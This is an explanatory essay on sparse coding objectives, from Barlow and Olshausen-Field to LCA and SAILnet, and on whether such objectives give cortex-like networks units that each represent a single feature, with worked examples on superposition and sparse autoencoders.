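# Sparse coding objectives in cortex-like models: would they give units that each mean one thing?

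## What a sparse code is, and what is asked of a cortex-like model

Sparse coding represents things with a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Neuroscientists developed the idea to explain how the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, encodes sensory input. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on natural images and obtained elements that resemble the patterns to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond most strongly. In the 2020s researchers used the same mathematics in sparse autoencoders, which they fit to a trained language model to split its internal activity into pieces that a person can describe.

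If a sparse code makes a finished network easier to read, a network could also be built around one from the start, as the cortex may be. The aim is for each unit to mean one thing, so that nobody needs a second tool to separate the meanings. It is not obvious that this would work, and even less obvious that it would keep working as the network grew.

### Three codes for the same four objects

As an example, eight units could represent a red apple, a green apple, a red car and a green car. A *unit* is one element of a network, such as an artificial or biological neuron, whose activity an observer can read directly. For simplicity, each unit here is either on (1) or off (0).

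| Object | Local code | Sparse code | Dense code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red apple | 10000000 | 10001000 | 10101010 |
| green apple | 01000000 | 01001000 | 01100110 |
| red car | 00100000 | 10000100 | 01101001 |
| green car | 00010000 | 01000100 | 10011010 |

In the local code, each object has its own unit. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares this to a computer keyboard, where each key stands for one character. In the sparse code, two of the eight units are on for each object, one for its colour (units 1 to 4) and one for its kind (units 5 to 8). This code could also represent blue things and boats. In the dense code, about half the units are on for any object, as in the binary codes that computers use for text. When every pattern is in use, an observer has to check every unit to identify the object.

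Local, sparse and dense codes differ enormously in how many patterns they can express. With N units, a local code has N patterns and a dense code has 2^N. A sparse code with exactly k units active has as many patterns as there are ways to choose k units out of N. For 100 units with 5 active, that is (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 75,287,520, compared with 100 for the local code and about 1.3 × 10^30 for the dense code. A dense code needs only 27 units to express as many patterns as the sparse code does with 100.

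Földiák explains that a network with a local code can attach a response to an object in a single trial, but nothing it learns about a red apple carries over to a green one. Dense patterns overlap so much that new learning disturbs old, and mapping the code to the right response usually takes several layers and many examples. Sparse patterns overlap only where objects share active units, so learning can carry over between those objects with less interference than in a dense code. A sparse code can also represent several objects at once, but if too many units are active, "ghost" items that were never presented appear among the real ones.

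*Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* disputes that sparseness is worth its drawbacks. It calls weaker generalization the worst of them, and argues that silent synapses and inhibitory interneurons (cells that damp the activity of others) can provide the learning speed and memory capacity usually attributed to sparseness. This dispute matters more for why a brain would use a sparse code than for readability, which is not among the seven properties that Földiák's comparison covers.

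For graded inputs such as images, the on-off picture becomes a sum. Sparse coding describes an input x as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where the d's are learned patterns and the a's are the activities of the units, nearly all of them zero. The set of patterns is the *dictionary*, and finding it from data is *dictionary learning*. A dictionary with more elements than the input has dimensions is *overcomplete*. *Inference* means finding the few active elements for a given input once the dictionary is fixed.

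The training objective combines the error in reconstructing the input with a penalty on activity, such as |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|, called the sparsity term. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that such a penalty is not enough by itself. If all the units were identical, silent on most inputs and firing together on the rest, each would look selective, but the few inputs that drove them would activate the whole population. The need to reconstruct the input accurately rules this out, because identical units add no information.

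All of this concerns *activation sparsity*, which means that few units are active on any one input. A network can have either this or *weight sparsity*, where most connections between units are exactly zero, without the other.

### Features, and units that carry several of them

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as redness or being written in French, whether or not a single unit carries it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They write with the third in mind and concede that it is slightly circular. The circularity is a serious problem for anyone asking what happens as networks grow, because the definition assumes that a large enough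 network gives every feature a unit. The second definition avoids that problem but excludes properties that a network has discovered and people have not.

A unit that responds to only one feature is *monosemantic*. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. Monosemantic units seem to be rare in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to the same essay, GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, or under 2 per cent. Some of the rest may be monosemantic in a way that GPT-4's explanations did not capture. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a unit that tracks the entropy of a gas. A researcher who knows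 little thermodynamics would see it rise with heat and also when two gases mix, and would wrongly conclude that it is polysemantic.

Neuroscience has a related term, *mixed selectivity*, for a neuron that responds to a combination of task variables, such as the colour and position of a cue. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity together as an issue that the two fields share. The terms are close but not synonymous, because polysemanticity involves unrelated features and the variables in a laboratory task may be related.

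Why would a unit carry several features? One reason is almost trivial. Suppose a network has two units and represents two features, A with strength a and B with strength b. In the tidy arrangement unit 1 has activity a and unit 2 has activity b. Now turn the axes by 45°:

unit 1 = (a − b)/√2, unit 2 = (a + b)/√2

When A appears alone at strength 1, both units have an activity of 0.71. When B appears alone at strength 1, unit 1 has an activity of −0.71 and unit 2 has an activity of 0.71. Both units now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. No information is lost, because adding the two activities and dividing by √2 gives a, and subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 and dividing by √2 gives b. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 45° turn to show that polysemantic responses can be a property of the coordinate system, since the directions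 of the two features remain perpendicular.

A sparsity term can undo this turn. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the units' absolute activities. For a lone feature at strength 1, the penalty is 1 in the tidy code and 1.41 in the turned code. When both features are present, it is 2 in the tidy code and still 1.41 in the turned code, because unit 1 falls silent. If each feature appears independently with probability p, the average penalties are 2p and √2·p(2 − p), so the tidy code has the lower penalty when p is below about 0.59. Rare features therefore end up on their own axes. Requiring non-negative firing rates has a similar effect, because the turned code would need a cell to fire at a rate of −0.71, though a network could get around that by adding a baseline.

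Without such pressure, it makes little sense to ask what a single unit means. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a *privileged basis* when something in the architecture makes its axes special, such as a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. The *residual stream* of a transformer, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, has no privileged basis, so a single coordinate is no more likely to mean something than any other direction.

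The other reason, *superposition*, is harder to remove. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so three features in two units must overlap, and rotating the axes cannot give each feature its own unit. In the smallest case in Shi and colleagues, a single unit represents two features, A and B, and its activity is A minus B. An activity of +1 means A, −1 means B, and 0 means neither. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one in ten thousand, and the total expected squared error is 0.0002. Using the unit for A alone and ignoring B gives an error of 0.01, fifty times as much. The lower error depends on treating positive and negative activity separately, because a purely linear readout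 recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Features A and B can share units with little error because they seldom occur together in the data. Sparse coding relies on the same sparsity, so the conditions that favour it also favour packing features together when a network has too few units. A penalty on activity cannot give three features a unit each when there are only two units. The network has to drop a feature, or someone has to add a unit. The LessWrong essay argues that almost every proposal to solve superposition with an idea from neuroscience or older machine learning has instead addressed polysemanticity from other causes, such as the turned axes. This criticism applies directly to cortex-like models, so every result about them should be checked for which cause of polysemanticity it addresses.

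### Why the variables of a cortex-like model come without labels

A *cortex-like model* is an artificial network that learns a model of its inputs under assumptions taken from the cerebral cortex. One such assumption is that each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and another is that firing rates are non-negative. The designer chooses the architecture and the learning rule, while training determines what the network learns about its inputs.

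Byrnes (revised 2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, hypothesizes that the real cortex also learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are at first no more useful than chance and that it learns everything it later does well. He distinguishes this from a blank slate, since the learning algorithm and the large-scale wiring are innate. He notes that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis. An artificial network that starts from random weights learns from scratch whether or not the cortex does, so the dispute hardly matters for artificial models.

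Unlike the variables in a program, the units of a learned model have no names, and the training objective doesn't supply them. Suppose unit 42 has come to stand for elephants and unit 7 for curved edges. Swapping the two units along with their dictionary elements doesn't change the reconstruction or the sparsity penalty. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which sparse coding provably recovers the variables that generated the data, but only up to a reordering of the units. Someone still has to look at what unit 42 responds to and label it.

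### From sparse activity to a readable model

People who hope for readable cortex-like models tend to treat three claims as one: that the activity is sparse, that each unit carries one feature, and that a person can read the whole model. Counting active units is enough to check the first claim but not the other two, and neither of those follows from the claim before it.

In the example of the apples and cars, the pairs of active units could instead be assigned at random, still with two units of eight active. Units 2 and 7 might come on for a red apple, 2 and 4 for a green car, 3 and 8 for a green apple, and 3 and 5 for a red car. The code is as sparse as before, but unit 2 now responds to red apples and green cars, which share neither colour nor kind. Földiák raises this possibility under the heading "Beyond sparseness", and says that what the components stand for is much more significant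 than how many are active. From a random sparse code, an observer can identify which item is present but can't learn how it resembles other items.

There is reason to expect sparse codes to do better than random. An image of millions of pixels has relatively few causes, which are the objects in the scene and their positions, and Foldiak and Endres suggest that this is why a search for sparse components tends to find the causes. Klindt and colleagues describe an encouraging 2012 study in which Murphy and co-workers compared a non-negative sparse code for words with a standard dense one. The two predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. On a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, precision was 46 per cent for the dense code and 92 per cent for the sparse one. This result came from a single layer of word statistics, though, rather than a deep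 network.

Even if every unit carried one feature, Byrnes doubts that the model as a whole would be readable. Some features may be impossible to describe, like the many implicit habits of a charismatic salesperson. There may also be millions of units, and reading ten million at one minute each would take a full-time reader about 83 years. A brain-like system would also keep learning, so the reading would go out of date, and a developer who paused to redo it would fall behind one who did not. Byrnes calls it a red herring whether such a model is easier to read than a language model, because these problems arise either way. Automatic labelling now greatly weakens the objection about the number of units, but it doesn't help with features that have no short description, and a correct label can still become wrong when the model changes.

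A label is also little evidence of use, because a unit can have a clear description even if the rest of the network does not use it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from lowest to highest: (1) some decoder can detect the feature in the activity; (2) a decoder can read it accurately; (3) its direction can be recovered; (4) substituting a reconstruction leaves behaviour intact; (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the way claimed; and (6) an account in terms of features predicts how the network behaves in cases the account was not fitted to.

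The main questions about a sparsity term in the objective are therefore whether it takes a model from sparse activity to one feature per unit, and whether that result holds as the model grows. Growth adds units but also lets a network represent more features, so the outcome depends on which number rises faster. Klindt and colleagues think the possible variables in the world most likely far outnumber the units in any visual cortex or current language model. Elhage and colleagues found many neurons that each respond to one feature in the early layers of an image classifier, and very few in large language models, which at least shows that size alone does not give one feature per unit.

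### Dictionaries built in and dictionaries fitted afterwards

Sparse coding can be part of a model's training or be applied after the model is trained. A cortex-like model learns its dictionary during training and passes the sparse activities to the next layer. If a unit stands for apples, whatever the model then does about apples can use that unit's activity.

The alternative is to train a network without regard for readability, freeze it, record its activity on many inputs, and then learn an overcomplete dictionary for the recordings. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that reconstructs its input through one wide hidden layer, most of whose units are inactive on any given input. This method does not change the original network's performance, and it can in principle separate features that the network holds in superposition, because the dictionary can have many more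 elements than the recorded layer has units.

It is hard to tell whether the features an SAE finds are the network's own. The network never used the fitted dictionary, and Shi and colleagues report that SAEs can split one feature of the network into several elements. They also cite a 2026 result that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the elements belong to the network.

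A built-in dictionary largely removes that doubt, because its elements are the network's own parts. But the sparsity term competes with the rest of the objective throughout training, and every extra element adds computation each time the model runs.

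## Sparse coding of natural images, 1961 to 1997

Nerve cells transform the signals from the eye several times on the way to the cortex. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what these transformations are for, and gave most space to the idea that they reduce redundancy. A message is redundant when it contains less information than its channel could carry. A relay in the nervous system can reduce redundancy without losing information by using the fewest impulses for the most common inputs.

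In Barlow's smallest example, two nerve fibres, A and B, enter a relay, and two others, X and Y, leave it. In any short interval, each fibre either fires or does not. A and B both fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. The frequencies in this table are invented, but the code follows Barlow's rule.

| Input | Times per 100 intervals | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 85 | neither |
| A and B | 9 | Y |
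| A alone | 5 | X |
| B alone | 1 | X and Y |

The input uses 24 impulses per 100 intervals and the output only 16, yet the input can still be recovered exactly from the output. Fibre Y is easy to label because it fires whenever B does. Fibre X fires when exactly one of A and B fires. An experimenter who tested A and B only separately would see X respond to each, and would miss that it is silent when both fire. This two-output network from 1961 already showed that a code can use fewer impulses without every unit being easy to interpret.

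In the same paper, Barlow went further and found it "amusing to speculate" that a very few cells, perhaps only one, might represent the whole sensory scene at any instant. The sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, and a larger population can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of some 10,000. A million cells that together produced ten impulses a second would have a larger vocabulary than the writer and a faster rate, and each cell would fire about once a day.

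In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow listed five "dogmas". One holds that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. Sparse coding objectives combine the same two goals, completeness and few active neurons, but the dogma gives no procedure for finding out what each neuron should respond to.

### Field's measurements of natural scenes

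Whether a few cells can represent an image depends on the image. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, shows this with two artificial pictures. One is a scatter of dots in which each pixel is on with probability 0.01, so a code with one unit per pixel needs only about 1 per cent of its units. A Fourier code, whose units are waves that span the picture, would need almost all of its units. The other picture is a sum of ten such waves. The Fourier code describes it with ten of its 65,536 units, while the pixel code needs a large share of its units.

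Natural scenes fell between these extremes. Field took six photographs in England and Greece, avoiding buildings and roads, and coded each with arrays of model cells. Each cell covered a limited region of the picture and a limited band of spatial frequencies (how coarse or fine the patterns of light and dark are). He varied the width of the band, kept the number of cells roughly equal to the number of pixels, and measured how much of the picture's variance the most active cells carried. For most pictures, that share was largest when the band was 0.5 to 1.5 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). Simple cells, part of the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, have bandwidths in about that range.

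Such a code has as many cells as pixels, so it is no shorter than the original picture. It replaces correlations among neighbouring pixels with a pattern of activity in which each cell is nearly silent most of the time and occasionally responds strongly. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, called this a "sparse distributed" code and contrasted it with a "compact" one, which keeps a small set of cells and drops the rest. In a sparse distributed code, all cells are equally likely to respond across the whole class of images, but each is unlikely to respond to any one image. He proposed high kurtosis as the sign of such a code. Kurtosis is high when most values lie near zero and a few lie far away. Across 55 calibrated scenes, it peaked when the bandwidths of the code matched those of cortical cells.

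Field said that six pictures could not prove anything, and the larger sample of 1994 reduced that concern. A more serious limitation is that he chose the general shape of the model cells in advance and varied only a few of their properties. His measurements show that cortical cells suit a sparse code better than the alternatives he tried, but not whether a network optimized only for sparseness would develop such cells.

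### The objective of Olshausen and Field

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, put that question to the test by starting from random elements and letting training shape them. Their model is the weighted sum from the previous section. An image patch x is a list of pixel intensities, each dictionary element dᵢ is a small picture of the same size, and each activity aᵢ can be positive or negative. Training minimizes

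E = ‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error summed over the pixels. In the second, S is a penalty on activity, σ sets the scale for measuring that activity, and λ sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy.

They tried three forms of S, and all gave qualitatively similar results. Each gives a lower total penalty when activity is concentrated in one unit than when it is spread over two. The table compares two units at activity 1 with a single unit at √2, which has the same total squared activity. They did not use the form in the last row, which is included for comparison.

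| Cost S(u) | Two units at 1 | One unit at √2, one silent | Corresponding distribution of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of u | 2.00 | 1.41 | exponential |
| log(1 + u²) | 1.39 | 1.10 | Cauchy |
| −exp(−u²) | −0.74 | −1.14 | peaked, with no standard name |
| u² | 2.00 | 2.00 | Gaussian |

The last column comes from a second way to read the objective, which Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, credit to George Harpur. Suppose that an image really is a weighted sum of elements plus Gaussian noise of variance s², and that nature draws each activity independently with probability proportional to exp(−βS(a/σ)). The negative logarithm of the joint probability of image and activities is then, up to a constant,

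‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖²/(2s²) + β Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

Multiplying by 2s² gives E, with λ = 2s²β. Minimizing E for a given image therefore finds its most probable activities, and the sparsity weight λ should be larger for noisier images.

Choosing S thus amounts to choosing a prior, a belief about the activities before seeing the image. A sparse prior has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. At equal variance, an exponentially distributed activity falls within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a Gaussian one. It falls more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 1,200 draws, compared with once in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. The prior also assumes that the activities are independent, which matters a good deal for what the units come to mean.

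### Inference and learning

The algorithm alternates between inference and learning. Inference adjusts the activities for one patch until E stops falling. Apart from constant factors, each activity changes at the rate

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ is the match between element i and the image, found by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and summing the results. Cᵢⱼ is the same product for elements i and j, so an active unit suppresses others whose elements resemble its own. The last term, in which S′ is the slope of the cost, pulls activity towards zero. These terms resemble excitation and inhibition closely enough that later researchers built circuits to implement them.

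Suppression makes an overcomplete dictionary workable. If two elements match an edge fairly well, the better match accounts for most of it and leaves little for the other to represent. A network that only multiplied the image by each element would activate both.

The learning step keeps the activities fixed and changes the dictionary. Each element moves by an amount proportional to the average, over recent patches, of

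(x − x̂) aᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction. An active unit's element moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed, and a silent unit's element stays where it is. One loophole needs closing. Doubling every element and halving every activity would leave the reconstruction unchanged and lower the penalty, so the network could appear sparser without any real change. The algorithm prevents this by adjusting the length of each element so that all the activities keep equal variance.

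Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images whose components they knew. They composed some images from a few active pixels, others from a few gratings, and others from a few overlapping patches of stripes. In every case the learned dictionary matched the components. In the pixel and grating tests, each component was active independently of the others, as the prior assumes.

For the main experiment they took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 pixels square, and cut out patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They filtered the images beforehand, because coarse patterns hold most of the variance in natural scenes and would otherwise dominate the squared error. The dictionary had 192 elements. The algorithm updated it after every 100 patches, and the dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. The companion paper reports a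 smaller version with 144 elements on patches of 12 × 12 pixels.

Neither dictionary has more elements than its patches have pixels (256 for the 16 × 16 patches and 144 for the 12 × 12 patches). The filtering removes some of the finest detail, so the patches have fewer meaningful dimensions than pixels. Even so, the best-known demonstration of sparse coding did not use a very large dictionary of the kind researchers now fit to language models.

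### Localized, oriented and bandpass elements

Nearly all the elements came to look like short stripes or edges. They were *localized* (each occupied a small part of the patch, apart from a few coarse ones), *oriented* (their light and dark regions stretched along one direction) and *bandpass* (each was limited to a range of spatial frequencies). Simple cells have these three properties, and Olshausen and Field say that no earlier learning algorithm had produced a full set of elements with all three.

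The learned elements matched simple cells reasonably well, but not exactly. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2. Training raised the kurtosis of the activities from 7 to 20 and lowered their entropy from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance. The kurtosis was already 7 with random elements, so the sparsity term alone makes activity somewhat sparse whatever the dictionary contains. Later comparisons with recordings from the cortex tested the model more strictly.

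A dictionary element also differs from a *receptive field*, the region and pattern of light that drives a cell. The element is what a unit adds to the reconstruction. To find the receptive fields, Olshausen and Field presented small spots at every position and recorded each unit's response. The fields resembled the elements but were somewhat smaller, because units compete and the sparsity term makes each one more selective. Anyone who labels a unit by its element alone will therefore get its responses slightly wrong, even in a single-layer network.

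Principal component analysis, which several earlier groups had used, gives different elements. It finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance in the images as possible, and each pair of activities is uncorrelated. Applied to natural images, it produces wave-like patterns that spread across the whole patch. The first few look oriented, but only because they combine a small number of coarse waves. Olshausen and Field point out that the same components appear when the images are random noise with the same strength at each spatial frequency as natural scenes, so the components do not reflect the edges in those scenes.

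Principal component analysis cannot capture lines because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, and a line involves at least three. If two neighbouring pixels are dark, a third is likely to be dark if it lies on the line through them, and pairwise statistics cannot express this. In the companion paper, Olshausen and Field measured the joint statistics of all pixel pairs within eight pixels of each other in a picture of squiggly lines, and generated a new picture with similar statistics. The new picture had no lines, but when they used the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead, the result did have lines.

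The u² row of the cost table also helps explain the failure. A squared penalty is the same for two units at 1 as for one unit at √2, and no rotation of the activities changes it. A Gaussian prior therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Requiring perpendicular components ranked by variance does pick a set, but that requirement is a mathematical convention and has little to do with what is in the picture.

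### Independent component analysis

*Independent component analysis* reaches similar elements by a different route. It assumes as many elements as input dimensions and no noise, so the dictionary has an inverse W and the activities are simply a = Wx. Training looks for the W that makes the activities as independent as possible, in the full statistical sense rather than only in pairs. A common way to do so is to maximize

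log |det W| + average of Σ log p(aᵢ)

With a heavy-tailed p, the second term is a sparsity cost with its sign reversed. The first term prevents W from shrinking to zero, which would make every activity tiny and the code useless. In sparse coding, the squared error prevents such tiny activities.

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski developed an algorithm of this kind and published its results on natural scenes in 1997. Most of the learned filters responded to edges. Olshausen and Field had already cited Bell and Sejnowski's early results in 1996 as a replication by a related model. The agreement makes it less likely that the edge filters are an accident of one algorithm. It is weaker evidence that sparseness in particular is responsible, because independence and sparseness lead to nearly the same solution for images.

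The two methods differ most in inference. Independent component analysis needs only one multiplication by W, so each unit's response depends on how well the image matches its own filter, whatever the other units do. It cannot have more units than inputs. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, derived a learning algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries from a probabilistic model, arguing that the extra elements allow a better approximation to the distribution of the data. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, explained that because the elements of an overcomplete code overlap, the code uses only those that a given image needs, and a unit's response is no longer a simple weighted sum of the pixels. They suggested that this might explain the weak nonlinearities of real simple cells in the cortex.

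This competition both helps and hinders interpreting the network. It stops several units from firing for the same edge, but it also means that a unit can stay silent when the feature it represents is present.

### A unit for a frequent combination

An image with two pixels is enough to show how that happens. Suppose that cause A brightens the first pixel and an unrelated cause B brightens the second, and that the dictionary has three elements:

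d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2

The first stands for A, the second for B, and the third for both together. The network minimizes half the squared error plus 0.1 times the summed absolute activity. When causes A and B are both present, the input is (1, 1), which the network can represent in two ways.

With the first two elements, the best activity for each is 0.9, under 1 because of the penalty. Each pixel is then off by 0.1, half the squared error is 0.01, and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. With the third element alone, the best activity is √2 − 0.1, or about 1.314. Half the squared error is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.131, for a total of about 0.136.

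Using the third element gives a lower objective, and adding the others doesn't lower it further. With unit 3 at its best activity, each reconstructed pixel is still about 0.071 too low. Raising unit 1 by a small amount ε would reduce the error term by 0.071ε but add 0.1ε to the penalty. So unit 1 stays at exactly zero, even though A is present.

Unit 1 therefore means "A without B" and unit 3 means "A with B", so no unit means "A" regardless of B. A person who tested the network with A alone would label unit 1 "A", and the label would fail whenever B was also present. Barlow's fibre X had the same problem for much the same reason, since both codes reduce activity by giving a combination its own output. The network's code is as sparse as possible, with one active unit for every input that isn't empty.

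Training could produce d₃ if the dictionary has a spare element, because any co-occurrence of A and B makes the combination worth having. If A and B each occur independently on one input in ten, both occur on one in a hundred by chance, and a third element still saves 0.054 each time. Another use for the spare element might save more, but the objective has no term that favours causes over coincidences.

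If there is room for only two elements, the combination has to displace one of the originals. These are the lowest costs with each pair:

| Input | Elements for A and for B | Elements for A and for A with B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| B alone | 0.095 | 0.207 |
| A and B | 0.190 | 0.136 |

The second pair has the lower average cost when A and B occur together more than about 2.1 times as often as B occurs alone. With that pair, the network represents B alone as "A with B" at an activity of 1.07 and "A" at −0.66, even though A is absent. If activities cannot be negative, as firing rates cannot, the cost of B alone is 0.316 and the threshold rises to about 4.1, which makes the combined element harder to justify but does not rule it out.

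The objective is the same whether A and B are two halves of one object or two objects that happened to be side by side in the photograph. Causes that occur together so often probably have a common source, and in natural images this is often true, so it is reasonable to expect sparse coding to find something useful. If A and B are the two halves of an object, a unit for both might be the best one in the network. An edge is itself a frequent combination of pixels, and a unit for an edge is more useful than a separate unit for each pixel. But having few active units coincides with having one unit per cause when the causes occur independently and the dictionary has about the right number of elements. Olshausen and Field could make the causes independent in their artificial tests, which is impossible with photographs.

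The result also does not depend on the absolute-value penalty. With exact reconstruction, the choice is between two units at 1 and one unit at √2, the comparison in the earlier table of costs. All three of Olshausen and Field's cost functions are lower for the combined element, as a plain count of active units would be.

### How readable is an edge detector?

People often cite the edge-like elements as evidence that sparse coding gives interpretable units, and in a weak sense it does. A person can describe an element as "a boundary from dark to light, tilted at 45 degrees, near the top left" and predict roughly which patches will activate its unit. The wave-like principal components are much harder to connect with anything in a scene.

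The description covers a pattern of light, though, and reveals little about what produced it. The same boundary could be the side of a tree trunk, the rim of a shadow, a stripe on an animal or a crease in a leaf. Whether the unit counts as monosemantic therefore depends largely on whether a reader takes its meaning to be the pattern in the image patch, which stays the same, or the cause of that pattern in the scene, which varies.

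No object has a unit of its own. An apple whose outline crosses twenty patches needs at least twenty active units, and if the apple moves a few pixels, the network may describe it with a different set. An observer who interpreted every active unit in this layer correctly would still have only a list of edges. To recognize the apple, a later stage would have to learn which sets of units correspond to it.

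Field had warned in 1987 against describing cells of this kind as feature detectors. His analysis did not favor any object or event, or consider what might matter to an animal. It measured information by how much images vary, so a patch of gravel could count as highly informative. The 1996 objective makes no such distinctions either, because squared error counts a pixel error of a given size the same in a face as in a hedge.

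Olshausen and Field claimed only to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They left open whether the remaining statistical structure in natural images could explain the complex, highly nonlinear responses of cells at later stages of the visual pathway. Barlow had proposed in 1961 that the nervous system removes redundancy in successive stages, each working on the shorter messages from the stage before, until a single impulse corresponds to a complex feature. Olshausen and Field could not test this proposal because their network had only one layer.

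## From one layer to circuits and hierarchies, 1990 to 2021

Olshausen and Field's algorithm minimizes its objective again for every patch, which is easy on a computer. Neurons in the cortex would have to reach the minimum by exciting and inhibiting one another. They would also have to learn the dictionary from the signals each cell receives, without access to the total reconstruction error.

Földiák had proposed local learning rules of this kind in 1990, for a network of on-off units. The connection from an input to a unit strengthens when both are active. Inhibition between two units grows when they are active together more often than chance would predict, which pushes them to respond to different patterns. Each unit's threshold rises when it is active more often than a target rate and falls when it is active less often, so every unit stays rarely active without going permanently silent.

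### Inference by competition

The *locally competitive algorithm* (LCA), which Rozell, Olshausen and colleagues published in 2008, connects a circuit directly to the sparse coding objective. Olshausen, in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*, describes a system of many neuron-like elements working in parallel, where the inhibition between two units usually runs in one direction only. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which changes at the rate

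duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ

The sum runs over the other units. As before, bᵢ is the match between element i and the image, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between elements i and j, all of length 1. The −uᵢ term is a leak that returns the state to zero when there is no input. The unit's output aᵢ is uᵢ − λ if the state exceeds a threshold λ, and zero otherwise. (The general version also allows negative outputs.)

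When the states stop changing, each active unit's element matches the unexplained part of the image with a strength of exactly λ, the firing threshold, and each silent unit's element matches it with a strength of at most λ. These are the conditions for a minimum of half the squared error plus λ times the summed activity, so the circuit's firing threshold is also the objective's sparsity weight.

The two-pixel image (1, 1) and the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 from the previous section illustrate the competition. The elements' matches with the image are 1, 1 and 1.41, and the third element overlaps each of the others by 0.71. With a threshold of 0.1 and all states starting at zero, the outputs change as follows, with time in units of the leak's time constant.

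| Time | Output of unit 1 and of unit 2 | Output of unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 30 | under 0.01 | 1.29 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.31 |

At the end, unit 3 inhibits units 1 and 2 by 0.93 each, which holds their states at 0.07, just below the threshold. Units 1 and 2 are silent, so they don't inhibit unit 3. The circuit has settled on the code that the previous section found to have the lowest objective value.

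The circuit takes a long time to settle. The first two elements together make the same image as the third, so moving activity from units 1 and 2 to unit 3 hardly changes the reconstruction, and only a small reduction in the penalty drives the move. Dodds (2018), in *Statistical learning models of sensory processing and implications of biological constraints*, reports that running the circuit for 20 time constants usually works well. In this example, all three units would be active at that point. Dodds also describes starting the threshold at half the largest match and lowering it gradually, which here would silence units 1 and 2 after about 15 time constants. The label an observer gives a unit in such a circuit can therefore depend on when they read its activity.

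### Learning from local signals

LCA is less convincing as a model of real neurons. Its units output continuous numbers, whereas neurons send spikes. The inhibition between two units must equal the overlap of their dictionary elements, which neither neuron can measure. Dodds adds that good reconstruction requires each unit to inhibit some units and excite others. This violates Dale's principle, under which a neuron has the same kind of effect on all its targets. Making all the interactions inhibitory noticeably worsens the reconstruction.

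SAILnet, the "sparse and independent local network" that Joel Zylberberg and colleagues published in 2011, addresses these problems. Its units spike when their state crosses a threshold and then reset to zero, and aᵢ is the number of spikes in response to an image. The learning rules closely resemble Földiák's:

change in dᵢ ∝ aᵢ(x − aᵢdᵢ)

change in inhibition Wᵢⱼ ∝ aᵢaⱼ − p²

change in threshold θᵢ ∝ aᵢ − p

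Here p is the target average number of spikes per image. Each rule uses only quantities present at the connection or unit it changes. Dodds shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the learned inhibition moves towards the overlaps LCA requires if the input is *whitened* (its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance). He argues that this may be why the retina removes correlations between neighbouring points before the signal reaches the cortex.

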